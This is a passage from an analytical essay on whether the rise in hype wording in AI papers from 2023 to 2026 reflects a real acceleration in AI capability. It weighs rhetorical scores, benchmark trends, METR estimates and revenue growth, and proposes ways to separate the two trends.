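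| Research done by AI | May rise sharply afterwards | May rise before or during it | May rise as staff try new tools | Claims rise but output doesn't |
| Use and revenue | Rise within months | Lasting faster growth | Trials rise and may fade | Early sales, then cancellations |
| Papers and company mentions | Rise after a delay | Rise gradually | Rise first | May rise |
| Rhetorical score | No change | No change | No change | Rises |

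### Wording and capability from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, authors began to word their papers more strongly and AI systems began to improve faster. Nobody set the thresholds for this comparison in advance, so it is weaker than a test of a future claim would be.

Rhetorical scores at ICLR and the use of hype words across many fields both rose markedly from about 2023, before the acceleration in capability that Ho and colleagues date to April 2024. At that point, the yearly gain on their scale rose from 0.352 to 0.689, a 1.95-fold increase. Under the fifth step, a researcher should report the size of this increase and that it fell just short of the 2-fold threshold they had chosen for detection.

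The acceleration of 2024 probably didn't start the change in wording, because the wording began to change earlier. The change could still have been a response to earlier advances such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, both released by March 2023.

The rhetorical score is better evidence because it holds each paper's results constant, so its increase suggests a change in style. Hype words also became more common in all 23 fields that Cunningham and colleagues examined. Writing tools are a more natural explanation for this than faster progress in AI, which would probably not make results stronger in every field at once.

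The evidence for faster progress doesn't depend on how authors describe their work. A model's benchmark score is the same whether its developer calls it "novel" or "revolutionary". Customers also spent far more than forecasters had expected. Developers may have tuned their models to benchmarks, but that alone wouldn't explain why revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025.

The changes in wording and capability may still share a cause, since improvements in language models may have led more authors to use them for writing. To test this, a researcher could compare the claims in abstracts written with and without a language model, before and after April 2024. If the acceleration led authors to claim more, abstracts written without a model should also claim more after that date.

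Raw counts of the word "breakthrough" and bursts of papers on language models can't separate the two trends, because either trend could produce them. It is too early to compare five years of citations for papers from 2023. A high correlation between wording and benchmark scores wouldn't help either, since any two series that rise steadily over the same period are strongly correlated.

The evidence is consistent with a real acceleration in 2024 and a rise in hype that began earlier and had largely separate causes. The case for a further acceleration since October 2025 is weaker. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in public results came from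 catching up with the leading companies.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that public models alone could be read as showing one step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out. A forecaster without access to those models can check whether public models keep up the faster pace once Anthropic and its competitors release their next systems.
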